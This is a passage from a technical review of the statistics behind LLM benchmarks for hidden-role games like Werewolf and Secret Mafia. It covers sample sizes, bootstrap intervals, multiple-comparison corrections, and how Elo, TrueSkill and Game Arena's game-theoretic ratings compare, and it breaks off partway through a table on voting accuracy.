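For 18 wins in 30 games, *w* is 0.6 and the formula gives (0.664 ± 0.187)/1.128, or 42% to 75%. The model's long-run win rate might be below half, or as high as three quarters. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of simple video games, every model lost all 25 attempts at one game, so the Wilson interval for each model's win rate on that game is 0% to 13%.

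These intervals account only for chance. In *WordPolo* (2026), a word-guessing benchmark, one version of Qwen 3 solved 36% of 50 puzzles, with an interval from 24% to 50%, but only 18% of 1,500. A model with a true rate of 18% would solve at least 36% of 50 random puzzles about one time in 500, so probably either the two sets differed in more than size or the model was run differently on them.

### Games needed to detect a difference

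The power of a test is the probability that it detects a difference that really exists. Evaluators commonly aim for 80% power at the 5% significance level. For two models with true win rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each then needs about

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

games. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, includes a calculation of this kind. The last two columns below apply when the win rates concern a single role in eight-player Werewolf with randomly dealt roles. A model is then a werewolf in a quarter of its games and the seer in an eighth.

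| True win rates | Games per model | Games per model, werewolf role only | Games per model, seer role only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 90 | 360 | 720 |
| 60% and 50% | 385 | 1,540 | 3,080 |
| 55% and 50% | 1,560 | 6,250 | 12,500 |

With only 30 games per model, a test would detect the ten-point difference in the second row about one time in eight. An observed gap must reach about 25 points to be significant with that few games, so whenever the test detected the difference, the observed gap would be at least 2.5 times the true one.

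A mixed table requires even more games because the other models dilute the effect of the one being tested. In the earlier example of six villagers, detecting the effect of changing the model in one seat takes about 3,700 games per model, compared with 93 for changing it in all six.

It is even harder to establish that model A is the better liar and model B the better detective, because this claim compares two gaps, each with its own error. Detecting that A's lead as a werewolf is ten points larger than its lead on the village side takes about 2,000 games per model. *A Unified Arena for LLM Agents across Diverse Eurogame* (2026) makes this kind of comparison across two board games, with nine scenarios each. The gap between two models changed by 30.6 points when the harness changed, but the interval runs from −5.6 to 69.4, which includes zero.

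### Why eight seats are one observation

An eight-player game of Werewolf adds eight entries to a results table, but they all depend on which side won. Counting each of the six village seats separately would turn 500 games into 3,000 results. The standard error of the village's win rate would then appear to be 0.9 percentage points when it is actually 2.2, making the confidence interval too narrow by a factor of √6, or about 2.4.

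*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) describes the same problem in reading tests that ask several questions about each passage. On one of these tests, the standard error rose from 0.44 to 1.34 after the calculation grouped questions by passage. Each further question about a passage still adds some information because scores within a passage are only partly correlated, whereas further seats on the same team add none because teammates' results are perfectly correlated.

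He and colleagues compare every pair of opposing players, so a six-player game with two werewolves yields eight identical results. Over 18 competitive games, each model's 1,012 episodes become about 3,700 results, and the paper calculates its intervals by resampling those results instead of the episodes. For Werewolf alone, this would make an interval too narrow by a factor of about 2.8. He and colleagues report that the intervals do not overlap for 38 of the 45 pairs of models, but a correct calculation would probably give fewer such pairs.

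The ranking is more reliable than the intervals. A random fifth of the episodes gives nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94. But the models in this pool differ widely in strength, which makes them easy to rank.

The remedy is to resample whole games, a form of the method called the bootstrap:

1. From the *n* games played, draw *n* at random with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
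2. Keep all the seats and results of each drawn game together.
3. Recalculate the win rate, gap or rating from the drawn games.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more. The middle 95% of the recalculated values is the confidence interval.

Resampling whole matches also accounts for the link between two models that shared a table, since their results stay together in every draw. *Multicultural Spyfall* (2026) used 1,000 such draws. Its ratings were accurate to about 11 points over ten scenarios combined and to about 35 points within one scenario. The error within one scenario is about three times larger, as expected with a tenth of the games.

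### Repeated deals and shared opponents

Replays of the same deal can depend on each other, because its names, seats and roles may favour the same side each time. Suppose the village's chance of winning varies between deals with a standard deviation of 20 points. Fifty deals played ten times each would then give a standard error of 3.5 points, compared with 2.2 for 500 different deals. When deals are replayed, the bootstrap should resample deals and keep all the replays of each one together.

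*The Internal Anatomy of Strategic Choice in Large Language Models* (2026) follows this rule for games that it presents in four equivalent forms, and the Eurogame study does so for its scenarios. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues likewise resample poker hands in blocks of 100, because their models remember earlier hands within a block.

When games share a few opponents and teammates, the confidence interval describes a model's performance with those particular players. Claude Opus 4.1's win rate as the villager in Mini-Mafia, for example, depended heavily on its companions. With 500 games spread over five companions, the margin of error for its average with those five is at most 4.4 points. The margin for companions in general is much wider because only five were sampled, and more games with the same five will not reduce it.

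### Testing all 45 pairs

Ten models form 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would produce 2.25 false differences on average, and the chance of at least one would be about 63%. That chance would be 90% if the tests were independent, but each model appears in nine tests, so false differences tend to cluster.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so with 45 pairs each p-value must be at most 0.11%. Detecting a difference between 60% and 50% with 80% power then takes about 825 games per model, compared with 385 without the correction. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 5%/45, the next with 5%/44 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is more lenient because it limits only the expected share of false findings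 among those reported.

The correction for multiple comparisons has to account for every comparison the evaluator made, including those left out of the published table. The *evalci* library does this by running all pairwise comparisons before it adjusts any result.

### Ranking cycles in Game Arena

Another sign of too few games is a cycle, in which model A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. No ranking can agree with all three results. Cycles can be real, as in rock-paper-scissors, but noise also creates them by reversing the result between two closely matched models.

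Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues counted cycles among their eight Werewolf models, such as A beating B, B beating C, and C beating A. One model beats another if it won more of the games in which their results differed. In 1,000 bootstrap samples, each the size of the full 31,472-game dataset, they found an average of 0.047 cycles per sample. With only 1,000 games per sample, the average was 2.048. The full dataset has no cycles, so those in the smaller samples are almost certainly noise.

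A thousand games still gave useful information about the ranking. If the count covers only cycles of three, eight equally good models would produce 14 on average, so the two cycles found with 1,000 games mean that most of the order was already right. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues report no sample sizes between 1,000 and 31,472, so the test does not show how many games would have been enough.

A ranking without cycles can still leave some places unsettled. Gemini 3 Flash is rated 124 and GPT-5.2 is rated 122, and even with all 31,472 games, the interval for each model's rank includes both second and third place. If the true gap is two rating points, confirming it would take roughly 240,000 games with the two models on opposite sides, so an evaluator would do better to report a tie.

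### A study with 30 games per condition

In *Even More Deception*, Fauchard, Carichon and colleagues (2026) ran a much smaller Werewolf experiment and reported its uncertainty. They secretly changed one player's goal, making the player either individualistic (caring only about surviving) or malevolent (wanting its own team to lose). Four models played 30 games for each combination of role and goal, and the researchers compared the village's win rate with its win rate when every player had its normal goal.

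The paper gives Wilson intervals for every win rate and p-values from Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples because it counts the possible arrangements of wins and losses directly. With samples this small, the choice of test can change whether a result counts as significant. With Llama 3.3 70B, the village won 20 of 30 games (67%) with a normal doctor and 12 of 30 (40%) with an individualistic one. Fisher's test gives *p* = 0.069 for this difference, while an uncorrected chi-square test gives 0.038, which would count as significant. The published table of p-values has "Chi-square" in its caption, but its value for this comparison comes from Fisher's test.

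Sixteen of the 32 comparisons are significant at the 5% level, where chance alone would give one or two. Fauchard and colleagues do not correct for multiple tests. They cite conjunction testing, in which a claim counts as supported only if every test behind it is significant. Holm's method would leave three of the 16 significant, and Benjamini–Hochberg would leave 14. All three involve a malevolent player on the village side, and all 12 comparisons of that kind were significant before correction. The finding that such a player hurts the village is therefore solid, but the size of the effect for a particular model and role is uncertain.

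Those 12 results are less independent than they look. To save money, Fauchard and colleagues reused normal games as the baseline for several roles. They reasonably argue that this introduces no systematic bias, but it does let chance variation in one baseline affect several results. If the village happened to win too many of one model's baseline games, every role tested with that model would appear to do more damage.

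One individualistic player on the village side lowered the village's win rate by 13.75 points on average, but only one of the 12 comparisons was significant. With 30 games per condition, a drop of that size is significant less than 20% of the time, and reaching 80% power would take about 190 games per condition. Pooled together, the 12 comparisons are good evidence that the effect exists, because the average drop would be about 2.8 standard errors even if the baseline contained only 120 different games.

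### How little one result reveals

Work on training also suggests that wins and losses carry little information. In *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026) rewarded small models with 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. In Werewolf, the average reward peaked at about 0.88 and ended near 0.38. In Avalon, it went from 0.23 to 0.39 but averaged only 0.25. When they instead rewarded Qwen2.5-7B for identifying hidden teams in Avalon, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 78%.

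Zhang and colleagues conclude that a game's final result is a sparse and noisy signal. This is indirect evidence about benchmarks, because training can fail for reasons unrelated to sample size. But an evaluator also gets just one win or loss from a game with dozens of statements and votes.

Scoring those smaller decisions provides more data. He and colleagues analysed 2,082 votes from 270 games of Werewolf, nearly eight per game. Votes in the same game influence each other, so the bootstrap should still resample whole games. Scores also have to differ between models to be useful for comparison. In Game Arena, every model scored close to the maximum for successful voting because the players usually agreed on a target before they voted.

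### Getting more from each game

If two models play the same deals, the evaluator can pair their results and subtract them deal by deal. If the paired results have correlation *r*, the variance of the difference is 1 − *r* times what it would be without pairing. Telling 60% from 50% takes 385 games without pairing, about 190 if *r* is 0.5, and about 345 if *r* is 0.1. Pairing saves games only if some deals are easier than others for both models. Miller recommends pairing because the same test questions are usually hard for both models, but there is less reason to expect this in hidden-role games, where identical deals soon develop differently.

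Fixing the seed makes the game engine reuse the same random numbers, such as those for roles and speaking order. The models' answers still vary, so this helps only to the extent that the engine's randomness decides games. Evaluators can reduce the variation in answers by lowering the temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its words, but Miller advises against it because it changes the behaviour under test. Lowering the temperature can even increase the variance between questions. For example, if a model's chances of answering correctly are spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, always choosing its likelier answer makes every question a sure success or a sure failure.

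Starting from a saved mid-game position removes the luck of earlier play. Li, Liu and colleagues did this in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) to test whether a player's wording affects other players. They played 30 seven-player games of Werewolf, saved the state at the start of each day, and replayed the days with one player's statements reworded. They also replayed each day without rewording, and 14–16% of the other players' votes still changed. Without that control, they could have mistaken this variation for an effect of the rewording.

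Simpler wording changed votes 4.2 percentage points more often than a neutral paraphrase did, and more elaborate wording changed them 3.9 points more often. The uncorrected p-values were 0.020 and 0.009, but after Holm's correction for 15 tests the smallest was 0.13, so Li and colleagues rightly don't claim an effect on votes. Their null result on trust is more informative, because the intervals rule out a change of more than 0.03 points on a ten-point scale.

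The 4,335 replays come from only 30 games, so the bootstrap resampled whole games. An evaluator could compare models the same way, by placing each in the same saved positions. This assumes that the positions resemble those the models would reach on their own, and that behaviour during one day affects the final result.

Playing the same number of games for every pair of models wastes many of them on one-sided contests. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan et al., 2026) describes an adaptive scheduler for Game Arena that regularly fits ratings to the results so far and estimates a confidence level for which model in each pair is better. A pair keeps its full quota of games up to 95% confidence, above which the quota shrinks towards zero. The scheduler reduced the number of games played by 61.7% across ten kinds of game, none of which had hidden roles.

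The saving depends on the scheduler estimating its confidence correctly. Two of the ten games put two players on each side, and the scheduler counted each of their results four times, once for every pair of opponents. This halves the estimated standard error, so a true confidence of 84% looks like 98% and the scheduler stops too early. For the eight games without this error, Plomecka and colleagues report a saving of 61.9%.

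Checking results repeatedly also raises the risk of a false finding. If an evaluator tests two equally strong models at the 5% level after each of ten equal-sized batches of games, and stops at the first significant result, that risk is about 19%. The scheduler limits this risk because it can resume games between a pair of models when its confidence drops. Plomecka and colleagues use that confidence only to guide scheduling. Anyone who publishes comparisons from such a schedule needs a statistical test designed for repeated checks.

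A statistical model that pools a player's results across roles can give a steadier estimate for a rare role. Suppose a language model wins five of eight games as the seer (62.5%) and 40% of a large number of games in other village roles. The pooled estimate for the seer is about 42% if win rates in different roles typically lie within five percentage points of a model's average, and about 50% if they typically lie within 15.

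The answer depends almost entirely on that assumed spread, and eight games are too few to check it. The evaluator has to estimate the spread from all the models together, which assumes that it is similar for each. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) points out a related weakness in statistical models that use one figure for the variation between groups of questions, and suggests comparing their results with standard errors calculated directly from the groups. Pooling works worst for a language model that is good at everything except being the seer, because it would pull the model's poor seer results up towards its average.

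## Choosing and reading a rating

Benchmarks for hidden-role games use Elo ratings, TrueSkill, and the game-theoretic evaluation behind Game Arena's Werewolf leaderboard. Each weights roles, teammates and opponents differently.

### Elo and the Bradley–Terry model

If models A and B have Elo ratings *R*_A and *R*_B, the probability that A beats B is

*P* = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(*R*_A − *R*_B)/400)).

This gives the 64% mentioned earlier for a 100-point lead, and 50.3% for a two-point lead. Only differences between ratings affect these percentages, so the zero point is arbitrary. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues assign 0 to the lowest-rated model.

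In the original Elo system, ratings change after every game. The winner gains *K*(1 − *P*) points and the loser gives up the same number, where *K* is a chosen step size and *P* is the winner's predicted chance of winning. With *K* = 32 and equal ratings, a win earns 16 points. The final ratings depend on the order of the games, which suits chess players because their strength changes over the years. A language model normally stays the same throughout a tournament, so fitting the Bradley–Terry model makes more sense. It uses the same formula for *P* but finds the ratings that best fit all the results at once. At those ratings, each language model's predicted number of wins equals its actual number.

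#### What happens to a team result

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) points out that Elo applies only to symmetric two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues adapt it to Werewolf by counting each game as a win for every member of the winning team over every member of the losing team. A game with two werewolves and six villagers therefore gives 12 pairwise wins. A winning werewolf gets six of them, and a winning villager gets two.

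This conversion implicitly weights the roles. In 100 games with randomly dealt roles, a model plays about 25 as a werewolf and 75 for the village, and each group of games yields about 150 comparisons. The two sides therefore count equally, although the model played three times as many games for the village. In the earlier example, model A won 70% of its games as a werewolf and 40% as a villager, while B won 50% and 48%. B wins slightly more games when roles are dealt randomly, but A wins 55% of its pairwise comparisons and B only 49%, so A would get the higher Elo rating against similar opponents.

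The conversion also makes step-by-step rating updates very volatile. With *K* = 32, a werewolf who wins at a table of equally rated players would gain 96 points from a single game.

Elo does not account for teammates' strength, so a villager gets the same credit for beating a werewolf whether its five partners are strong or weak. This evens out only if teammates are mixed at random.

### TrueSkill

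*TrueSkill(TM)*, by Herbrich, Minka and Graepel, generalises Elo to infer individual skill from team results. It gives each player a mean *μ*, which is the estimated skill, and a standard deviation *σ*, which is the uncertainty in that estimate. A new player usually starts with *μ* = 25 and *σ* = 25/3. A player's performance in any one game is its skill plus random noise with standard deviation *β*. A team's performance is the sum of its members' performances, and the team with the higher sum is expected to win (*SelfGoal*, 2024).

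After a game, each winner's mean rises by (*σ*²/*c*) × *v*(*t*), and each loser's falls by the same expression, using that player's own *σ*. *c*² is the sum of *σ*² + *β*² over all players, and *t* is the winners' total mean minus the losers', divided by *c*. The function *v* is large when the result is surprising and close to zero when it is expected. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the two-player version and the rule that shrinks *σ* after each game.

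TrueSkill adjusts each teammate's rating after a game according to how uncertain that rating is. The rating of a newcomer with *σ* = 8.3 moves almost nine times as far as that of a teammate whose *σ* has shrunk to 2.8, regardless of how either played. TrueSkill can separate individual skill from team results only over many games with changing teammates. *The Evaluation of Rating Systems in Online Free-for-All Games* (2020) criticises TrueSkill for assuming that teammates perform independently of each other. This is a serious objection in a game where a seer is useful only if other villagers believe it.

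#### Unequal teams

Adding up the members' skills also distorts ratings when one team is larger. In Secret Mafia, two mafia play against a village team of four. If all six players are new, the mafia's means add up to 50 and the village's to 100. With the usual *β* of 25/6, TrueSkill gives the mafia a 1.4% chance of winning, although they probably win most games. When they do win, each mafia member gains 7.7 points and each village player loses 7.7. When the village wins, each rating moves by only 0.1 points.

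Every mafia win raises two ratings and lowers four, so the average rating falls. It keeps falling until the two team totals match the actual results, which happens when the average is close to zero, or below zero if the mafia win more than half of the games. The level of a rating in such a game depends on the balance of the rules and on how long the pool has been playing. TrueSkill has no information about roles, so early on it scores an ordinary mafia win as a major upset.

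### Game Arena's game-theoretic evaluation

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues make the same objection to Elo as to raw win rates, that it mixes skill with the luck of the role. In a dataset as large as theirs, the luck of the draw hardly matters, because a model's share of werewolf games would typically be within about a quarter of a percentage point of 25%. The weight of each role still matters, and their method lets a game between three imaginary players decide it:

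1. Calculate each model's role-conditioned win rates over all games.
2. Set up a meta-game, a game about the evaluation itself. Two players each choose a model, and a third chooses a role. Each model player's payoff is its model's win rate in that role minus the other model's. The role player's payoff is the size of that gap, so it looks for roles that separate the models.
3. Find a correlated equilibrium. This is a set of probabilities for drawing a role and two models together, such that no player who is told only its own part of the draw could do better on average by choosing something else. There are usually many such equilibria, and the method takes the one with maximum entropy, meaning the most evenly spread.
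4. Rate each model by its average lead over an opposing model, in a role, when both come from that equilibrium.
5. Repeat everything on 1,000 bootstrap samples of the games to get 95% confidence intervals.

They chose a correlated equilibrium because a Nash equilibrium, in which the players choose independently, might settle on one role and make the rating depend on the noise in that role's results.

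#### Two models and two roles

Models A and B from the earlier example give these payoffs, in percentage points, when one player chooses A and the other chooses B:

| Role | Win rates (A, B) | Player with A | Player with B | Role player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 70%, 50% | +20 | −20 | 20 |
| Villager | 40%, 48% | −8 | +8 | 8 |

If both choose the same model, all payoffs are zero. The role player therefore chooses werewolf whenever the models differ, and has no preference when they are the same. Leaving out an adjustment for noise, the maximum-entropy correlated equilibrium is:

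| Role drawn | Both players have A | One has A, one has B | Both players have B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Werewolf | 20.0% | 19.4% | 4.7% |
| Villager | 20.0% | 0% | 35.9% |

B's rating is calculated from the opposing player's part of each draw. A fills that part as a werewolf in 29.7% of draws, where B trails by 20 points, and as a villager in 20.0%, where B leads by 8. B fills it in the remaining draws, where the gap is zero. B's rating is therefore −20 × 0.297 + 8 × 0.200 = −4.3. The same calculation gives A a rating of 0.

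In an equilibrium, no model can do better than the ones already in use, so the best model scores about zero and the others score lower. The werewolf gap is large enough to put A first, as with Elo. An evaluator who cares about wins from a random seat would still prefer B.

#### What the method leaves out

The equilibrium calculation starts from win rates averaged over all teammates and opponents. If a model had stronger teammates than its rivals did, its win rates would be too high and the equilibrium would not correct them. TrueSkill at least accounts for the ratings of everyone in the game. With random mixing and 31,472 games, the bias should be small, but with a few hundred games the same method could easily overrate a model that happened to have strong teammates.

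The adjustment for noise also ignores the number of games played. Before solving the meta-game, Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues replace each gap in win rates with the probability that a random draw around one model's win rate exceeds a draw around the other's. This is supposed to reduce the influence of poorly measured roles. But they define the spread of these draws as √(*v*(1 − *v*)) for a win rate *v*, which is the standard deviation of a single game's result and does not shrink as games accumulate. A lead of 70% to 50% therefore becomes a probability of 62% whether it comes from ten games or ten thousand. The adjustment reduces every gap to a similar degree and does little to single out the noisy ones.

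### Three schemes on the same games

Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues applied Elo, OpenSkill (a relative of TrueSkill) and their own method to the same 31,472 games, and all three ranked the eight models in the same order. Two voting methods that use only pairwise wins also produced that order. The table gives the published ratings with 95% confidence intervals.

| Model | Elo | Game-theoretic rating |
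|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 151 (144 to 160) | 0.10% (−0.01 to 0.21) |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 124 (116 to 132) | −0.36% (−0.67 to −0.05) |
| GPT-5.2 | 122 (115 to 130) | −1.12% (−1.72 to −0.52) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 110 (103 to 119) | −1.31% (−1.98 to −0.64) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96 (89 to 105) | −3.67% (−4.33 to −3.01) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 50 (43 to 59) | −5.23% (−6.05 to −4.41) |
| Grok 4 | 39 (33 to 48) | −5.28% (−6.17 to −4.39) |
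| GPT-5 mini | 0 (0 to 0) | −6.78% (−7.93 to −5.63) |

The paper's published intervals don't support its conclusion that game-theoretic evaluation has tighter intervals and tells models apart better, while Elo and OpenSkill struggle to separate the best ones. Elo and the game-theoretic rating each separate three of the seven neighbouring pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 overlap under both. Only the game-theoretic rating separates Claude Opus 4.5 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, and only Elo separates Grok 4 from GPT-5 mini. Of all 28 pairs, Elo separates 23 and the game-theoretic rating separates 22.

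Under the game-theoretic rating, the best models have narrow intervals. Gemini 3 Pro's is 0.22 points wide, compared with 2.3 points for GPT-5 mini. The top models' intervals are narrow at least partly because an equilibrium holds the top rating near zero.

Checking whether two intervals overlap is also a crude test. GPT-5 mini's Elo interval has no width because its rating is fixed at zero, so the other intervals describe each model's lead over GPT-5 mini, and uncertainty about GPT-5 mini widens all of them. A better test is to calculate the gap between two models in each bootstrap sample and see whether the interval for that gap excludes zero. Under one of the voting methods, Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked fifth and Claude Opus 4.5 ranked third or fourth in at least 95% of the samples, so the order of these two is settled even though their Elo intervals overlap.

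The choice of rating scheme did not change the models' order in this dataset, but conditions were unusually favourable, with many games, random roles and well-mixed tables.

### When TrueSkill and reward disagree

In *MINDGAMES*, Wang and colleagues compare TrueSkill with total reward (+1 for each win and −1 for each loss) in the MindGames competition. They report that small agents in Secret Mafia reached positive TrueSkill ratings with almost no total reward, while agents in the unrestricted division had higher rewards but lower ratings. The published game counts and win rates show how much the two measures can differ.

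| Agent | Division | Games | Win rate | Wins minus losses | TrueSkill |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLGaming | Small | 130 | 73.1% | +60 | 27.2 |
| Odyssean | Small | 106 | 46.2% | −8 | 18.4 |
| Phoenix | Small | 132 | 13.6% | −96 | 6.1 |
| Revac_8 | Unrestricted | 52 | 82.7% | +34 | 13.9 |
| awu_v1 | Unrestricted | 53 | 77.4% | +29 | −0.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Unrestricted | 538 | 50.6% | +6 | −3.7 |

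The description of near-zero reward fits Odyssean's agent, but clearly not RLGaming's or Phoenix's. The divisions do differ, though. Phoenix won 13.6% of its games but has a higher rating than awu_v1, which won 77.4%.

Matchmaking is one of two explanations that Wang and colleagues offer. An agent that meets opponents of its own strength wins about as often as it loses, so its reward stays near zero. This doesn't fit the small pool well, since win rates there ran from 13.6% to 73.1%. The explanation is more convincing for the unrestricted division, where the organisers kept baseline agents in the queue with ratings carried over from the first stage. Beating a low-rated baseline earns a full point of reward but raises the winner's TrueSkill rating only slightly.

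Their other explanation is that opponents' errors inflated the small agents' TrueSkill. The audit showed that errors affected nearly every game in that pool, and these errors may well have changed who won. But a win through an opponent's forfeit adds to total reward as well as to TrueSkill, so errors can make both measures misleading without making them disagree.

The unequal teams probably explain much of the rest. Every agent starts with a TrueSkill rating of 25, so Phoenix's 6.1, though positive, is a fall of 19 points. The seven small agents average 14.1 in Secret Mafia, but between 24 and 26 in the competition's other three games, where no side outnumbers another. Frequent mafia wins would cause this kind of drop. The unrestricted division's baselines brought ratings from a first stage with 5,332 games of Secret Mafia, so they had probably fallen much further, and agents who played them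 would have ended up on that lower scale. The size of the effect is uncertain because TextArena's *How We Calculate TrueSkill* describes the platform's system as a modified version but omits the details needed to reproduce it.

Within the small pool, TrueSkill and win rate order only three of the 21 pairs of agents differently. In one of these, Phoenix has a higher TrueSkill rating than Corleone's agent, 6.1 to 5.4, although Corleone's has the higher win rate, at 32.9%. With *σ* at 2.8 and 3.8, that rating difference is too small to be meaningful. The order at the top of the table is also uncertain. RLGaming leads Tungsten by 3.4 points, and each has a *σ* of 2.8, which gives RLGaming about an 80% chance of being the better agent under TrueSkill's own assumptions.

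### Duplicate tests and duplicate models

An Elo rating summarises average performance, so it depends on which games are included. Suppose model A beats model B in 80% of games under one set of rules and 30% under another. With equal numbers of games under each, A wins 55% overall and leads by 35 points. If the organisers add two more sets of rules that barely differ from the second, A's win rate falls to 42.5% and it trails by 53 points, although neither model has changed.

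Extra models can have the same effect. In this example, A beats B 60% of the time, B beats C 55%, and C beats A 60%. All pairs play equally often, so the Bradley–Terry ranking follows each model's average score.

| | A's average | B's average |
|---|---|---|
| C enters once | 50.0% | 47.5% |
| C enters twice | 46.7% | 50.0% |

A drops below B because the opponent it does worst against now counts twice. A company that enters several versions of one model could unintentionally cause such a reversal.

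Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) showed this on real data in *Re-evaluating Open-Ended Evaluation of Large Language Models*, using prompts instead of games. They compared 17 models on 500 prompts, with Gemini 1.5 Pro as the judge. Gemini 1.5 Pro also came first, and they warn that it may have favoured itself. They then added repeated copies of prompts on which it did badly. After 250 copies, it had fallen well down the Elo ranking, but it still came first in their own equilibrium ratings after 500.

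In one simulation, developers kept releasing whichever new model got the highest rating. When the rating was Elo, the models specialised in the skills that the prompts over-represented. With equilibrium ratings, the models kept improving across different skills.

#### Clone-invariant ratings

A rating is clone-invariant if an exact copy of a model or test gets the same rating as the original and leaves every other rating unchanged. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (2018) achieved clone invariance with Nash averaging, which rates models at an equilibrium of a two-player game. This is harder to achieve with three-player games because they can have many equilibria, and adding a copy may change which one the method selects.

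Choosing the equilibrium with maximum entropy does not solve this, because ordinary (Shannon) entropy treats copies as different options. With two options, the most even spread gives each 50%. If one of them appears three times, its copies together get 75%. Liu and colleagues instead use a version of entropy that accounts for how similar the options are, so copies share the portion a single option would get. Marris and colleagues avoid choosing an equilibrium. They minimize the largest gain any player could get by switching, fix the gains that cannot shrink further, and repeat this for the rest. A model's rating is the gain from switching to it, so a copy gets the same rating.

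Game Arena's method builds on Liu and colleagues' work, but Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues describe their selection rule only as maximum entropy. If they mean ordinary entropy, their ratings are not clone-invariant, and entering a second copy of B in the two-model example above would raise B's rating from −4.3 to −3.0.

The guarantee covers only exact copies. Liu and colleagues found that their rankings changed gradually with near-duplicates, which are far more common in practice. The seer, doctor and villager roles are near-duplicates, because all three win whenever the village does. A method that treats them as separate tests may give the village side more weight than the evidence justifies.

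Clone invariance is most useful on an open leaderboard, where anyone can add models or tests. If a benchmark includes many games of one kind because that situation matters most, an average with stated weights is better than a clone-invariant rating, which discards the repetition.

### Rules for reading a published rating

Ratings from different pools are not comparable, even if they use the same scheme and starting value. A 150-point lead among eight similar models is measured against different opponents than a 150-point lead in a pool with a much weaker bottom half. In a mixed-table game, a lead of 151 points means the better model's side wins about 70% of the games in which the two models are on opposite sides. It does not predict how a team of six copies of one model would do.

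The MindGames reference pool avoids this by keeping its agents' ratings fixed, so that only the new agent's rating changes. Fixing the ratings also removes an incentive the organisers discovered in the first stage, when agents raised their ratings by repeatedly beating weak baselines. However, a Secret Mafia rating from this pool depends on only four reference agents, and Wang and colleagues advise treating it as a local estimate.

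Comparing a model's rating as a deceiver with its rating as a detector requires a baseline, because the gap between them includes the game's own advantage for one side. That advantage can reach 200 points even when all players play randomly. Suppose a model's werewolf rating is 150 points higher than its villager rating, and the average gap in the same pool is 120 points. Only the remaining 30 points are specific to that model. They mean that it is better at deceiving, relative to detecting, than the average model in the pool, but not that it deceives better than it detects.

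Every rating should appear with the raw wins and games for each role. A model that wins 70% of its games as a werewolf and 40% for the village can have the same rating as one that wins 50% as a werewolf and 60% for the village, although they have opposite strengths. The counts also let readers weight the roles differently and calculate their own intervals. In Game Arena's dataset, an average model would have about 15,700 villager seats and 7,900 werewolf seats, but only 3,900 seer seats, so its seer results are the least precise. Wang and colleagues deliberately don't use any single measure from the reference pool as the headline score.

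## Which differences between larger and smaller models survive

A fair test of whether larger models lie better or catch more liars needs models that differ in size and little else. If GPT-5 mini and Claude Opus 4.1 score differently on a leaderboard, the gap could come from size or from anything else that OpenAI and Anthropic do differently. The best evidence therefore comes from model families in which one developer trained several sizes in much the same way.

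Even within a model family, size is often unknown. Developers of open-weight models usually publish the number of parameters (the values a model learns in training). Names such as "mini", "Flash" and "Sonnet" refer to product tiers, and developers don't publish the sizes of those models. A cheaper tier may also have been trained differently or reason for less time.

### Two ladders of known size

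He et al. tested Google's Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 32 billion. The Gemma models give the cleaner comparison of size, because comparing Qwen3-4B with the other Qwen3 models mixes the effects of size and training. Qwen3-4B is a separate release that always answers without extended reasoning, while the other two can reason at length but had that mode switched off.

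Each model played 54 matches of each of six hidden-role games, 324 in total. The published 95% intervals are about ±15 Elo points around each rating. They are about 2.5 times too narrow across these six games because they come from resampling pairs of players instead of whole matches. The last column roughly corrects for this.

| Step | Hidden-role ratings | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
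| Gemma 3, 4B to 12B | 903 to 1038 | 135 | 80 to 190 |
| Gemma 3, 12B to 27B | 1038 to 1053 | 15 | −40 to 70 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 4B | 857 to 916 | 59 | 5 to 115 |
| Qwen3, 4B to 32B | 916 to 1026 | 110 | 55 to 165 |
| Qwen3, 1.7B to 32B | 857 to 1026 | 169 | 115 to 225 |

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma is clearly stronger than the 4-billion one, with a lead that corresponds to winning about 69% of games between them. Going from 12 to 27 billion may have added no further strength. For Qwen3, the interval for the gain from the first increase in size barely excludes zero, and that gain would not remain significant after Holm's correction for the four single-step comparisons. The total gain from 1.7 to 32 billion is much larger than chance would explain.

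These gaps are between teams made up of copies of one model, so replacing a single player at a mixed table would make much less difference. The gaps also don't appear in every kind of game. In the four bluffing games, such as Liar's Dice, Gemma3-4B came third of the ten models and Gemma3-27B came last.

### Which side gains from size

A model's role gap is its minority-side rating minus its majority-side rating, so it changes with size only if one side gains more than the other. Averaged over the six games, after subtracting random play, the gap is +85, +103 and +72 points for the three Gemma models in order of size, and −84, +67 and +1 for the three Qwen3 models. Each rating is based on about 27 games, so chance alone could shift the difference between two of these averages by up to about 110 points.

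The Gemma changes are far smaller than that, so they show no sign that size helped deceivers more than detectors, though an imbalance of 100 points would be easy to miss. The change of 151 points between the two smaller Qwen3 models is larger than chance would usually produce, but 89 of those points come from Insider, where the smallest model has an odd result. Over the other five games, the change is 75 points, which is within the margin of about 120.

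Votes show more directly how well the majority side plays. The table shows how often each model's villagers voted for a living werewolf, and in how many of the six games its majority-side choices were reliably better than random. For Resistance, the measure is how often the model's leaders proposed a team without a Spy.

| Model | Votes for a werewolf (95% interval) | First day | Second day | Games better than random |
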